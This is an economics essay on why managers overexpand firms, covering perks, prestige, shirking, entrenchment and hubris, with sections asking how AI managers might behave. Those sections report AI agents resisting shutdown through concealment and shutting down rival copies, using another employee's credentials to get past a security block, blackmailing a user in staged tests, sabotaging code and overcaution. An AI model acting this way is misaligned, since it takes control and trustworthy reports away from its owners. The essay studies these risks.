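### Awards and board seats

Prestige is more closely connected with expansion. One sign is the extra board seats that Avery and colleagues found among acquirers. According to Chicago Booth, 41% of the 131 chief executives in their sample who made acquisitions gained at least one seat between 1986 and 1991, and 19% lost one. Of the 215 who made no acquisitions, 27% gained a seat and 31% lost one.

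Other companies may have wanted directors with experience of acquisitions, or taken a completed deal as a sign of ability. In that case the board seats are still a reward for the manager, but they don't show that anyone bought a company to get them.

Business awards offer a cleaner test of the effects of prestige, since most come from the media rather than the firm's owners. Malmendier and Tate (2008), in *Superstar CEOs*, collected awards from *Business Week*, *Financial World* and other organisations between 1975 and 2002. Winners tend to have had an unusually good run, so their results would probably have slipped even without the award. To allow for this, Malmendier and Tate compared each winner with a chief executive who had been about as likely to win but hadn't.

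Over the next three years, the winners' shares did 15–26% worse than those of the comparison group. Their pay rose, mostly through stock and options. Chief executives with more awards wrote more books and sat on more outside boards, and award winners had better golf handicaps than non-winners. Performance fell and pay rose together only at firms where shareholders had weak rights. As with the jets, this is evidence that status can make a manager more expensive and less attentive, but it doesn't show that status makes firms too big.

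Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson (2017), in *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards*, came closer to testing that by studying chief executives who didn't win awards. In a sample drawn from 1,500 large and medium-sized American firms, these executives made acquisitions more intensively after a competitor had won. A rival's award doesn't increase the pay a chief executive would get for running a larger firm, so envy is a plausible explanation.

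That envy may be good for the owners. *Competing with Superstars* reports that the shares of award winners' competitors did well after the award, especially if the competitor's own chief executive had no award and was not entrenched. These firms took more risks, innovated more and improved their operating results. The two findings are compatible if managers pursue status in more than one way. A manager who expects admiration for running a big company has a positive b, but one who expects it for running a profitable company has an extra reason to maximise N.

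### The preference for a quiet life

A larger firm also gives its manager more work, because new projects have to be found and supervised, and the arguments they cause have to be dealt with. If the manager dislikes the extra work more than they enjoy running a larger firm, b is negative. With b = −0.1, the manager in the example stops investing at $150 million, and the owners lose $2.5 million, the same as they would from overinvestment.

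In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tried to infer the sign of b from how managers behave when they have less to fear from shareholders. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers much harder to finance. Each law covered firms incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare factories that shared a local economy but differed in whether a law protected their managers. For example, one New York factory might belong to a firm incorporated in Delaware, which passed its law in 1988, and another to a firm incorporated in California, which passed none.

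Firms with protected managers became less likely to build or buy factories, by about 2 percentage points a year from an average of 6.5%, and less likely to close or sell them, by about 2.5 points from an average of 9%. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the size of the firms did not change significantly, although Baumol's and Marris's theories imply that protected managers would expand. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for white-collar staff, while productivity and the return on capital fell.

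The only sign of active empire-building was that the number of headquarters employees rose by roughly 10%. That fits Williamson's theory, in which managers like having staff around them, better than it fits the other two theories.

Giroud and Mueller (2009), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that the same laws hurt operating performance only in industries with little competition. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies also rose in those industries. Managers there seem to have spent the owners' money on making their own lives easier, whereas Jensen expected them to spend it on growth.

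Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge two limits to this evidence. Researchers disagree about how far the laws reduced takeovers, and the results describe the average manager, whereas studies of acquisitions include a larger share of empire-builders. In an average, some managers' overinvestment can offset others' underinvestment. If half of all managers had b = 0.1 and the other half b = −0.1, average investment in the example would be exactly the $200 million that owners want, yet every firm would be losing $2.5 million.

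### Telling builders from shirkers

In a later version of *Empire-Builders and Shirkers*, Aggarwal and Samwick (2003) proposed a way to tell whether managers overinvest or underinvest. A larger stake in the firm brings b closer to zero, whether b is positive or negative. Doubling the stake from 1% to 2% would cut the builder's investment in the example from $250 million to $225 million, but raise the shirker's from $150 million to $175 million. Because the owners gain in both cases, better performance alone can't distinguish the two types, so the test depends on whether investment rises or falls.

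They applied it to 2,227 American firms between 1993 and 2001. When they compared each firm with itself over time, larger stakes for top executives went with better performance and more investment. They would expect the yearly rate of investment to be 1.7 percentage points higher where the appropriate stake was 15% instead of 5%, against an average rate of 26%. They concluded that the typical problem was too little investment, and found no support for the idea that managers benefit privately from investing.

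Good investment opportunities could also produce the same pattern. A firm with better projects invests more, performs better and, in Aggarwal and Samwick's model, has reason to give its executives larger stakes, whether those executives are builders or shirkers. Aggarwal and Samwick tried to remove this effect by controlling for each firm's cash flow, but cash flow only roughly indicates the quality of future projects. They also measured investment as spending on property, plant and equipment, which leaves out the purchase of whole companies. Harford and Li found that executives gained from acquisitions and not from major capital spending, so the test may have measured the type of investment that executives had the least personal reason to pursue.

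Aggarwal and Samwick report that Hennessy and Levy reached the opposite conclusion, rejecting shirking in favour of empire-building. Hennessy and Levy used a smaller sample of 808 observations and treated having a founder as chief executive as a sign of a taste for empire. Founders may care more about their companies' size than hired managers do, so both results could be right about the people they cover.

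Human managers' b seems to vary widely, and its average may be close to zero or even negative. The studies of perks and awards give good reason to think managers take private benefits, but less reason to think those benefits make firms grow.

### Whether b is zero for an AI

Lavish perks are almost certainly a warning sign that depends on human motives. An AI manager has no use for a jet and can't enjoy the view from an office tower. If an AI-run firm buys these things, either they help the business or some person is benefiting. An investor who sees them should check whether they benefit the founder, the human staff or whoever wrote the AI's instructions. A founder may also enjoy the prestige of owning a large AI-run firm and set a growth target for that reason.

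An AI doesn't tire of supervising projects or dread an argument with a trade union either, so the main reason for a negative b may disappear. If the average human manager prefers a quiet life, this change could matter more than the loss of perks. Replacing a manager whose b is −0.1 with an AI whose b is zero would raise investment in the example from $150 million to $200 million and make the owners $2.5 million better off. A firm that starts to grow after an AI takes over may just be taking on projects its previous manager avoided.

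Closures would help distinguish the two explanations. A faithful manager with no aversion to effort should open more good factories and shut more bad ones, while a manager with a taste for size would open more good factories but resist shutting bad ones.

Prestige is harder to rule out because developers first train language models to predict text, most of it written by people. That text includes executives' memoirs, merger announcements and admiring profiles of people who built large companies. When an owner tells a model that it is the chief executive of a firm, it can draw on many examples of how people in that role talk and what they decide, so it may act out their ambitions without having any of its own.

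In the formula, b would then stand for a habit rather than an enjoyment. The owners lose $2.5 million whether the extra $50 million of investment comes from vanity or from imitation, so we can ask whether an AI invests too much without knowing whether it can enjoy anything.

But it isn't obvious which executives a model would imitate. Finance textbooks teach managers to reject projects with negative net present value, and many writers have mocked empire-builders or praised executives who returned cash to shareholders. Imitation could even reproduce the quiet life, since people have also written about many cautious managers who put off closing a factory. Later training may also weaken any of these habits. Because models learn from human writing, b could be non-zero, but we can't infer its size or even its sign from that.

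Imitation could also make a bad acquisition harder to recognise. Executives who buy a company for the prestige usually write that they did it for cost savings and strategic fit. A model that has learned from such documents can write a fluent case for a bad deal as well as a good one, so a well-written explanation should count for little unless the figures support it.

The remedies would differ too. Owners can reduce a human manager's b by giving the manager more shares, since b = B/α. An AI that was only playing a role would have no personal wealth for the shares to affect, but the owners could try changing the role. A system told to act as a trustee for the shareholders might invest less than the same system told to act as a visionary chief executive, whereas a new job title would probably do little to change a human manager's tastes.

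A researcher could test this directly by giving a model the same investment decision many times, with the same figures and goal, and changing only the job title or whether the press will report the decision. The case would have to be realistic and untidy, since a model given the formula for N(I) could calculate that the answer is $200 million. If the model invested more under grander titles, the likely cause would be imitation. If it overinvested by the same amount under every title, the cause would more likely be its score, poor forecasts, or the usefulness of resources for whatever it does next.

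## Job security and entrenchment, and whether an AI manager protects its position

A manager who doesn't enjoy running a large firm may still expand it to keep the job. Economists call managers entrenched when owners would find it difficult or expensive to replace them. Takeover defences are the best-known way for managers to entrench themselves, but investment is less visible to shareholders. Managers can spend the owners' money on assets that work best under their own management, or on unrelated businesses that make the firm less likely to fail and their jobs more secure.

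### Investments that make a manager costly to replace

In *Management Entrenchment*, Shleifer and Vishny (1989) imagined a railroad with a large free cash flow and a chief executive who is better at running railroads than anyone else available. The chief executive can upgrade the railroad or pay a dividend. Shleifer and Vishny argued that the chief executive will choose the upgrade even if the dividend would serve the owners better.

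Suppose the upgrade costs $100 million and the new track can't be resold. In present value, the upgrade brings in $90 million under the current chief executive or $70 million under the best replacement, so it loses money under either.

| | Without the upgrade | With the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the railroad under the current chief executive | $500m | $590m |
| Value under the best replacement | $480m | $550m |
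| Loss from replacing the chief executive | $20m | $40m |

The table leaves out the $100 million because the railroad can't recover it. The upgrade has doubled the cost of replacing the chief executive. A board that later recognises the mistake can't undo it, and would lose another $40 million by firing the chief executive who made it.

The chief executive can use that gap when negotiating pay. Suppose pay is a tenth of the gap, so that it rises from $2 million to $4 million, and the chief executive owns a share α of the firm, here 1%. Then

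manager's gain = α × (change in firm value before pay) + (1 − α) × (change in pay)

= 0.01 × (−$10m) + 0.99 × $2m ≈ $1.9m

The shareholders as a group lose $12 million, of which $10 million is waste and $2 million is extra pay. Shleifer and Vishny also count perks as pay, as well as wasteful pet projects that the board knowingly tolerates. The upgrade gives the chief executive bargaining power to use for any purpose, so the chief executive doesn't have to enjoy running a bigger railroad to want it.

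An investment entrenches a manager only if it is hard to reverse. Hiring does little to entrench a manager, because a successor can dismiss the new staff. The extra headquarters staff that Bertrand and Mullainathan found at firms protected from takeovers therefore look more like something managers enjoyed than an attempt at entrenchment.

The manager must also be better than the alternatives at running the new assets. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect managers to overexpand the businesses they are good at running, and perhaps to keep their other businesses too small. When an industry changes, the same motive can lead managers to diversify. A chief executive who rose through marketing is less useful to a firm that now needs to cut costs, but can become useful again by buying a company with established brands. Shleifer and Vishny expect the worst acquisitions from firms that are declining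 or trailing their rivals.

Entrenchment doesn't require physical assets either. A secretary can become hard to replace by keeping files in a way nobody else can follow. An executive can do the same through personal relationships. Steven Spielberg, for example, threatened to stop making films for Warner if his friend Steve Ross, the head of the company, left. Relationships like that could explain why a firm's share price sometimes jumps when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though firing the same person would have hurt the firm. After a death, the firm keeps many of the relationships and no longer has to pay the executive for them, whereas a fired executive can take them along.

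Shleifer and Vishny proposed a model but did not test it. They noted that, as the model implies, acquisitions often reduce the buyer's market value while sales of divisions almost always raise the seller's. But managers who buy companies for prestige or out of overconfidence would produce much the same pattern. Shleifer and Vishny conceded that it would be extremely hard to rule out the simpler view that managers just like the investments they make.

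### Diversifying to protect the job

Amihud and Lev (1981), in *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers*, asked why firms in unrelated industries merge. Such a merger makes the combined firm's results steadier, but shareholders can get the same steadiness by owning shares in both firms. Managers, however, usually have one job and can't spread the risk of losing it.

Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of failing, and failure would cost its chief executive ten more years of pay at $1.5 million a year. The firm can merge with an unrelated business that has the same chance of failing. If the two risks are independent and either business could support the other, the combined firm fails only when both businesses do, a 1% chance. The chief executive's expected loss of pay falls by 9% of $15 million, or $1.35 million. If the firm overpays for the other business by $20 million,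 a chief executive with a 1% stake loses $0.2 million on the shares, leaving an expected net gain of $1.15 million.

Amihud and Lev reported that two tests were consistent with this motive. Researchers came to cite their paper as evidence that managers will pursue unrelated mergers unless large shareholders watch them closely. In *Agency problems as antecedents to unrelated mergers and diversification*, Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998) reexamined the original 1960s data and added data from the 1980s. Neither set supported that conclusion. They also found no support for the wider belief that monitoring by owners changes what managers do.

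The dispute took up much of an issue of the same journal a year later. Amihud and Lev (1999), in *Does corporate ownership structure affect its strategy towards diversification?*, replied that firms with more concentrated ownership are less diversified, and that diversification generally destroys value. Denis, Denis and Sarin (1999), in *Agency theory and the influence of equity ownership structure on corporate diversification*, reviewed the evidence and agreed with them. Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1999), in *Ownership structure and corporate strategy*, answered that financial economists and management scholars read the same results differently because their beliefs and methods differ. Boyd, Gove and Hitt (2005), in *Consequences of measurement problems in strategic management research*, attributed most of the disagreement to measurement error and concluded that earlier work had underestimated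 the effect of size.

Even a solid link between ownership and diversification would not show why managers diversify. A manager with no large shareholder watching could just as easily be trying to run a bigger firm as to reduce risk.

### Evidence from takeover laws

Gormley and Matsa (2014), in *Playing it Safe?*, found a way to tell those two motives apart by measuring how risky firms became under the same state anti-takeover laws that Bertrand and Mullainathan used. The protected firms' share volatility fell by about 5% and their cash holdings rose by 13%. These firms also made 27% more acquisitions than unprotected firms in the same state and industry, and two-thirds of the extra deals took them into new industries. They became more likely to buy large, growing companies with plenty of cash flow. Their own shares lost 1.2% on average, relative to the market, when they announced a deal.

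An empire-builder needs money to spend, so Jensen's theory implies that the extra deals should come from firms with high cash flow and little debt. Managers worried about failure are more likely to be at firms with low cash flow and a lot of debt. The results fit caution better than empire-building. Diversifying acquisitions rose by 30% at firms with above-median debt and by about 25% at firms with below-median cash flow, but did not rise at firms with less debt or more cash flow.

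The extra deals also came only from firms whose managers owned relatively large stakes. In the merger example, a larger stake makes overpaying more costly for the manager, which should discourage the deal, but it also ties more of the manager's wealth to the firm, which increases the gain from making the firm safer. This is a problem for both the debt that Jensen recommended and the larger managerial stakes that other economists recommend, because each gives a manager more to lose if the firm gets into trouble.

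Bertrand and Mullainathan had concluded from the same laws that managers prefer a quiet life, which is hard to reconcile with a surge in deal-making. Gormley and Matsa say that earlier researchers missed the surge because of two statistical errors, including controlling for firm characteristics that the laws could change. They don't reject the quiet-life explanation altogether, because profitability fell at protected firms with little debt or little inside ownership, which fits managers who had stopped trying. On their account, the main problem depends on a firm's finances, and the same manager may be lazy in good times and overactive when the firm is in danger.

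Building up cash and making unrelated acquisitions are two of the usual warning signs for investors. They may point to empire-building at a rich firm with no debt, but at an indebted firm that is short of cash, they more likely point to a manager who is worried about losing the job.

### Why age and tenure matter

The increase in diversifying deals was strongest where the chief executive was under 55. The merger example shows why age could matter. The merger was worth $1.35 million to the chief executive with ten years of pay at stake. One year before retirement, it would save only $135,000 in expected pay, less than the $200,000 loss on the shares.

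The same reasoning applies to selling the firm. Gormley and Matsa cite work by Jenter and Lewellen showing that career concerns affect whether a target company's chief executive agrees to a takeover. A buyer often replaces the target's management, and a 50-year-old chief executive who is replaced loses many more years of pay than one who was about to retire.

Tenure entrenches managers mainly through manager-specific investment, because each year in office gives them another chance to add assets and relationships that depend on them. Long-serving chief executives also tend to be older, so tenure and age can be conflicting signs. After fifteen years in the job, a manager may be very costly to replace but have little reason left to resist being replaced.

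### What an AI manager could lose

An AI manager doesn't approach retirement, and it has no salary at stake. Dismissal ends a human manager's work, authority and access to the firm's money at about the same time, but for an AI these can end separately. The owner can stop the running copy and start another from the same model, hand the business to a newer model, or leave the system running and take away its access to the bank account.

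An AI system could resist any of these without being afraid. A manager scored on its closing cash balance can't raise the score after losing the account, and continuing to operate helps with almost any goal. A system could also resist by imitating machines in fiction, which often fight to stay switched on.

It is less clear what an AI manager would be protecting. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, consults another company's model, and works with small agents that no longer exist by the time anyone asks questions. They ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen. For liability, they want the law to identify units with stable and coherent goals, which may not match any single copy or model.

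What a system tries to preserve affects what an owner should expect it to resist:

| What the system preserves | Restart from the same model | Newer model with the same goal | Loss of the account | New goal, same manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Resists | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |
| The model | Accepts | Resists | Accepts | Accepts |
| The goal | Accepts | Accepts | Resists | Resists |

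A system that preserves its running copy would tend to protect an account that paid for its computing power, and one that preserves its goal might resist a successor it thought incompetent. The goal-preserving system is the least like a human executive, because it would tend to step aside for a better successor but object if the owner kept it in charge and changed its score from revenue to cash paid out.

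Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, in which an AI manager needs a digital certificate to sign contracts or spend money. They expect the managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a mistake could put the company's assets in the wrong hands. They think this would make such companies coherent enough for legal penalties to deter them. It could also make the companies hard to redirect, because if the managers choose who joins them, an owner who wants a new strategy may find that every candidate supports the old one.

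Neither of the mechanisms found in human firms applies straightforwardly to AI managers. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, the manager has to be better than the replacement at something, but a newer AI model may be better at everything. The older model's only advantage may be its familiarity with the firm. If that knowledge is in written records, the successor can read them, and it can also take over the old system's name and correspondence with suppliers. The advantage lasts only if the records are hard for other systems to use, like the secretary's files. In that case the developer may benefit most, since its next model may be able to read the files more easily than a competitor's could.

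Amihud and Lev's mechanism depends on a personal loss that the manager can't diversify away. A system that maximises its average closing cash has no such loss. It would have no reason to overpay by $20 million to make the firm safer, and might take more risk than a human manager would. Owners can unintentionally restore that caution, for instance by requiring, as Han and colleagues do, that cash never fall below zero. An AI manager that treats bankruptcy as total failure has reason to hoard cash and buy steady, unrelated businesses, even though it has no job to lose.

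### How models have behaved under threat

The most direct observation comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model released to a small number of trusted partners in June 2026. Anthropic automatically monitors most of its staff's use of its models. In less than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5 got around a restriction to achieve some version of what a user had asked for. Conflict between copies of the model was rarer still, with only one observed episode.

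In that episode, Anthropic had given mathematics problems to independent Mythos 5 agents. A fault sometimes put several of them in the same workspace, where they shared files, tools and a limit on their use of a service. Many of the agents shut down others that were sharing their resources and tried to avoid being shut down themselves, in some cases by concealment. Some mistakenly thought that a safeguard was shutting them down.

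The agents were copies of one model, so they can't have been protecting the model. Each seems to have been protecting its own running process or unfinished task. Part of this may have been ordinary troubleshooting, because an engineer who finds a duplicate program using shared resources will often stop it. Concealment goes further than troubleshooting, but it doesn't show that the agents valued their own survival, since an agent has to keep running to finish its task.

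Anthropic also looked for self-preservation in a broad audit. Two AI models, one of them Mythos 5 itself, each put Mythos 5 through roughly 1,450 scenarios, and a third model scored its behaviour on scales from 1 to 10. Scores for self-preservation and most other kinds of unprompted misconduct were very low, and similar to those of earlier Claude models. Anthropic found few examples that were even debatably concerning.

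These averages don't measure how the model behaves when someone threatens to replace it. The judge scored every session on every trait, even when the trait was irrelevant. If only one session in fifty involved a threat, a model that resisted as strongly as possible every time would still average less than 1.2. Anthropic says the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

The audit found a different problem that may matter more in business. Mythos 5 sometimes acted recklessly to complete an assigned task. In one session, a security rule blocked it from using a tool, so it finished the job with another employee's credentials, after noting in its reasoning that this was "ethically questionable". An AI manager whose owner cuts off its access to the firm's account halfway through a project might likewise look for a way around that decision, simply to finish the work.

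Older models have gone further in staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments from the year before, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. They saw similar misaligned behaviour in models from across the industry, including Anthropic's. Their 2026 update describes four more failures in frontier models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. These suggest that self-preservation is only one of several reasons an AI manager might act against its owners, and perhaps not the most important one.

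### How much the setting explains

One objection is that the experimenters create the threat themselves. They tell the model it will be shut down, give it a means of resisting, and count how often it resists. A model trained on many stories like this may simply be continuing the story. On this view, the results mostly reflect the prompt and are weak evidence of how an AI would run a shop.

That is a good reason not to treat the rates in such tests as forecasts. But most of the same conditions could arise in an AI-run firm without an experimenter. An owner who plans to switch to another supplier's model may discuss it in emails that the current system manages, and that system also has money and contacts. If it then plays the part of a threatened machine, it still harms the owner.

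The conflict between Mythos 5 agents is harder to attribute to a script, because nobody designed it as a test of survival. The conditions were still abnormal and depended on a fault in the set-up. Real businesses also have faulty software, so such conflicts could occur there too, though the need for a fault limits how often.

Contrived tests can also make a model look better than it is, if it behaves well because it recognises the test. Mythos 5 was somewhat more likely than many recent Claude models to consider that it might be in a test. When Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to reduce this awareness, the model's behaviour did not change dramatically. Anthropic took this as a sign that the awareness was probably not hiding serious misconduct, at least in the kinds of setting tested.

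None of these episodes involved a model spending a firm's money to make itself harder to replace, which Shleifer and Vishny's mechanism would require. The evidence that some models resist interruption is therefore stronger than the evidence that an AI manager would build an empire to protect its position.

Owners can limit the damage from entrenchment without knowing the manager's motive. Shleifer and Vishny note that head offices often give divisions a fixed budget and demand returns above the cost of capital. This slows investment, so the head office can see how a manager performs before committing more money. The owner of an AI-run firm could set similar limits on investment in assets that only the current system can operate, and could require records that a competitor's model can use. As in a human-run firm, a fixed budget would leave some good projects unfunded.

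## Hubris: expansion by managers who wrongly believe it creates value

A manager who gains nothing from a larger firm and isn't worried about losing the job may still build an empire by mistake. The manager means to serve the owners but overestimates what an expansion will earn, which economists call hubris or overconfidence. Giving such managers more shares doesn't solve the problem, because they then stake more of their own money on the same mistake.

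Malmendier and Tate (2004), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, modelled a manager who overestimates the return on every investment by a fraction Δ. In the earlier example, investing I million dollars had a net present value of 0.4I − 0.001I², so it brought in 1.4I − 0.001I² before subtracting the cost. An overconfident manager with a share α of the firm chooses I to maximise

α × [(1 + Δ) × (1.4I − 0.001I²) − I]

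If Δ is 10%, the manager invests about $245 million instead of $200 million. The manager expects the extra $45 million to add $2.3 million of value, but the extra investment costs the owners about $2.1 million, nearly as much as they lost to the manager with a mild taste for size. Changing α doesn't affect the decision here because α multiplies the whole expression, but for a manager who enjoys size, doubling α halves b.

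Overconfident managers also tend to think investors undervalue the firm's shares, so they spend freely when the firm has cash but hold back when they would have to issue shares. Jensen's selfish managers also spend more when cash comes in, so this pattern can't distinguish overconfidence from self-interest. Debt, Jensen's remedy, may help with both because it takes away the spare cash. Malmendier and Tate suggest a more active board or limits on the use of internal funds.

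### Roll's hypothesis and the winner's curse

Roll (1986) argued in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers* that hubris could also explain why firms pay more than the market price for the companies they buy. Suppose a target is worth exactly its market price of 100, and a takeover would add nothing. A potential bidder's estimate of its value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. If the estimate is below 100, the bidder does nothing, since shareholders won't sell for less than the market price. If it is above 100, the bidder makes an offer, and the estimates behind such offers average 110. The bidder's estimates are therefore right on average across all companies, but too high for every company it tries to buy.

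Competition makes this worse. If ten bidders make independent estimates in the same range, then on average

highest estimate = 80 + 40 × 10/11 ≈ 116

second-highest estimate = 80 + 40 × 9/11 ≈ 113

In an open auction, the price rises until the second most optimistic bidder drops out, so it averages about 113. The winner overpays by 13 even though none of the ten bidders is biased. To avoid this winner's curse, each bidder should assume its own estimate is the highest of the ten and lower it by about 16. Roll's overconfident bidders skip this correction because they trust their own valuations.

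*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) cites evidence of the winner's curse in sales of mineral rights and book rights, and in baseball's free-agent market. Inexperienced bidders are more prone to it, according to *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026). Roll pointed out that most managers make only a few takeover bids in a career, which leaves them little chance to learn.

If takeovers added no value, as one version of the hubris hypothesis holds, the target's shareholders would gain only what the buyer's lost. Stulz's observation that acquisitions generally create wealth overall counts against that version. But a buyer can also overpay for a deal that creates value, so hubris may still explain why buyers do badly.

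### Measuring overconfidence from executives' own options

Malmendier and Tate inferred chief executives' beliefs from how they handled their stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, usually within ten years. Executives can't sell their options or legally hedge them, and much of their other wealth depends on the firm. A cautious executive should therefore use an option once the share price is well above the fixed price, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classified chief executives as overconfident if they had ever kept an option into its final year when the shares were already at least 40% above the fixed price.

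They applied this measure to 477 large American firms between 1980 and 1994. Investment rose more with cash flow under overconfident chief executives than under others, especially at firms that depended on issuing shares.

Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, then studied takeovers by 394 of these firms. Overconfident chief executives made at least one acquisition in 16% of years and the others in 11%, which makes the odds 65% higher. Over the three days around a bid, the acquirer's shares lost 0.90% on average under an overconfident chief executive and 0.12% under the others. The overconfident group was about 11% of the sample but accounted for nearly half of acquiring shareholders' losses around bids, $2.15 billion out of $4.39 billion. Overconfident chief executives were also much more likely to buy companies in other industries.

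Holding on to their options distinguishes these executives from empire-builders, because an executive who knows that an acquisition will destroy value has a strong reason to cash in beforehand.

The main objection is that executives who hold on to their options may know good news that investors don't, or may just mind risk less than most people. If they had inside information, waiting should have earned them more. On average, they would have done slightly better by exercising the options a year earlier and investing in the S&P 500 index, though the difference was not statistically significant. The increase in acquisitions was significant only among those who lost by waiting, but the gap between them and those who gained could be due to chance. An executive who tolerates risk should still reject bad deals, and risk tolerance gives no obvious reason to diversify or to prefer paying in cash,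 both of which the overconfident group did. Business journalists were also more likely to describe members of this group as confident or optimistic.

Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, checked the late-option-holding measure against four-hour interviews with 67 people who later ran public companies. The nine who held options late had scored lower on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and general ability. Those scores are consistent with overconfidence, but the group is small and the interviewers didn't rate overconfidence itself. Bayat, in *Does CEOs holding of vested options measure overconfidence*, rejects the measure, arguing that conditions in the firm and the market largely drive the decision to hold. Malmendier and Tate's comparisons of chief executives within the same firm answer part of this objection. Still, the evidence that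 late holders make more and worse acquisitions is stronger than the evidence about why they do so.

### Whether AI managers overestimate themselves

An AI manager holds no stock options, but researchers can ask it for a forecast and compare the forecast with the result. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered language models a series of nine contracts to solve programming problems. A model could decline a contract or accept it, earning $1 for a correct solution and losing $1 for a wrong one. Each model could solve about half the problems, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

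Every model overestimated its chances, even after failing about half the time. The models' decisions were roughly rational given those estimates, as Malmendier and Tate assume of overconfident managers. Experience helped some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and broke even. Sonnet's estimates improved much less than its decisions did, so most of its gain came from caution. Overconfidence fell as Claude models became more capable, and the newest models in the study date from 2025, so current systems may be less overconfident.

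Language models are also subject to the winner's curse. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o bid for an item worth the same to every bidder. Each copy saw only a noisy estimate of that value. When winners paid their own bids, they lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven, for items worth between 20 and 29. When they paid the second-highest bid, as in the takeover example, they gained an average of 1.30 with four bidders and lost 2.83 with seven.

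GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly when each bidder knew how much it valued the item. When the item's value was uncertain but the same for all bidders, GPT-5-mini still strayed from the theoretical benchmark, though at most about half as far as GPT-4o. In two simpler kinds of auction, GPT-4o showed no sign of learning over 15 rounds.

Evidence from forecasting is mixed. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a study by Nel in which leading models were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. But *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in the probabilities that seven model versions gave for football results. An acquisition may be closer to Barkan and colleagues' contracts than to a football match, because its success depends partly on how well the forecaster will run the business. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking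 the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that five models avoided most of the decision-making biases it tested, but tended to rate themselves above average.

Human approval of an AI's large purchases may be a weak safeguard. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that advice from a model made people's answers more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. An owner who must approve a purchase may therefore become too sure of the AI's case for it.

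### Escalation and excessive caution

People often put more money into a failing project because they chose it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated a classic experiment on this with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model played a finance executive who picked one of two divisions for research funding, saw that division's results, and then divided another $20 million between the two. It gave its chosen division $14.4 million after good results and only $4.7 million after bad ones. After bad results, a division chosen by a predecessor got slightly more, $5.2 million, which is the reverse of the human pattern.

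The results changed when two copies of the model discussed the decision. They escalated in 99.2% of trials when they were equals and in 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. In the final version, the model played a vice-president who had backed the failing division for over twenty years, held stock options that depended on it, feared for his job and reputation, and had a divorce and a child's tuition to pay for. On average, it gave that division 69% of a $50 million budget.

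The vice-president's story combines so many pressures that we can't tell which mattered. An owner needn't put any of them in an AI manager's instructions. The story does support the idea that a model can act out an executive's motives without having them. The result for equals is more worrying, since AI-run firms often use several agents.

Other experiments found little sign of escalation. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether money already spent would make OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B more likely to continue with something. The effect was zero in nine of twelve conditions and under two percentage points in the rest, regardless of the subject matter or the persona the model had to adopt. *Agon* (2026), a report on an automated research system, describes agents making the opposite mistake and dropping a line of research after one negative result.

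Agents can also fail to act on a correct judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents recognised that a source was returning useless results, but rarely stopped to answer even after five such judgements. An AI manager with this habit might keep funding a project it already rates as a failure. That would look like hubris, but better forecasts wouldn't fix it.

Some models are too cautious to build an empire by mistake. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), most models were close to neutral about risk, but Claude Opus 5 strongly avoided it in six scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so when choosing an investment portfolio. Chen and colleagues saw one agent become passive after building up cash. Such caution can also hurt a firm. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) cites research that found bold, timely shifts of resources to be one of the strongest predictors of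 a firm's long-term performance.

Poor results can also come from not checking the facts. In Han and colleagues' finance simulation, only 16% of the AI trials lasted to the end. Two human finance professionals always survived and scored $152.2 million, nearly twice the best model's $78.8 million. The professionals reconciled the accounts regularly, which most of the models did not do.

Owners can make such neglect worse by charging an agent for its computing time. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, agents in a simulated vending business that paid for each use of the model went from weighing refund requests to dismissing most of them, often without reading them. An agent under the same pressure might put too little work into valuing an acquisition.

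### When all ten bidders use the same model

Suppose the ten bidders in the takeover example rely on the same AI model and feed it the same data. They all get the same estimate, which is still equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120. Every bidder drops out at that price, so chance decides the winner rather than who is most optimistic. The estimate that sets the price now averages 100, down from about 113.

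However, the target's shareholders still refuse any offer below 100, so a sale happens only when the shared estimate is too high. The price then averages 110. There are about half as many takeovers as before and each overpays by a little less, but all ten firms share every valuation error.

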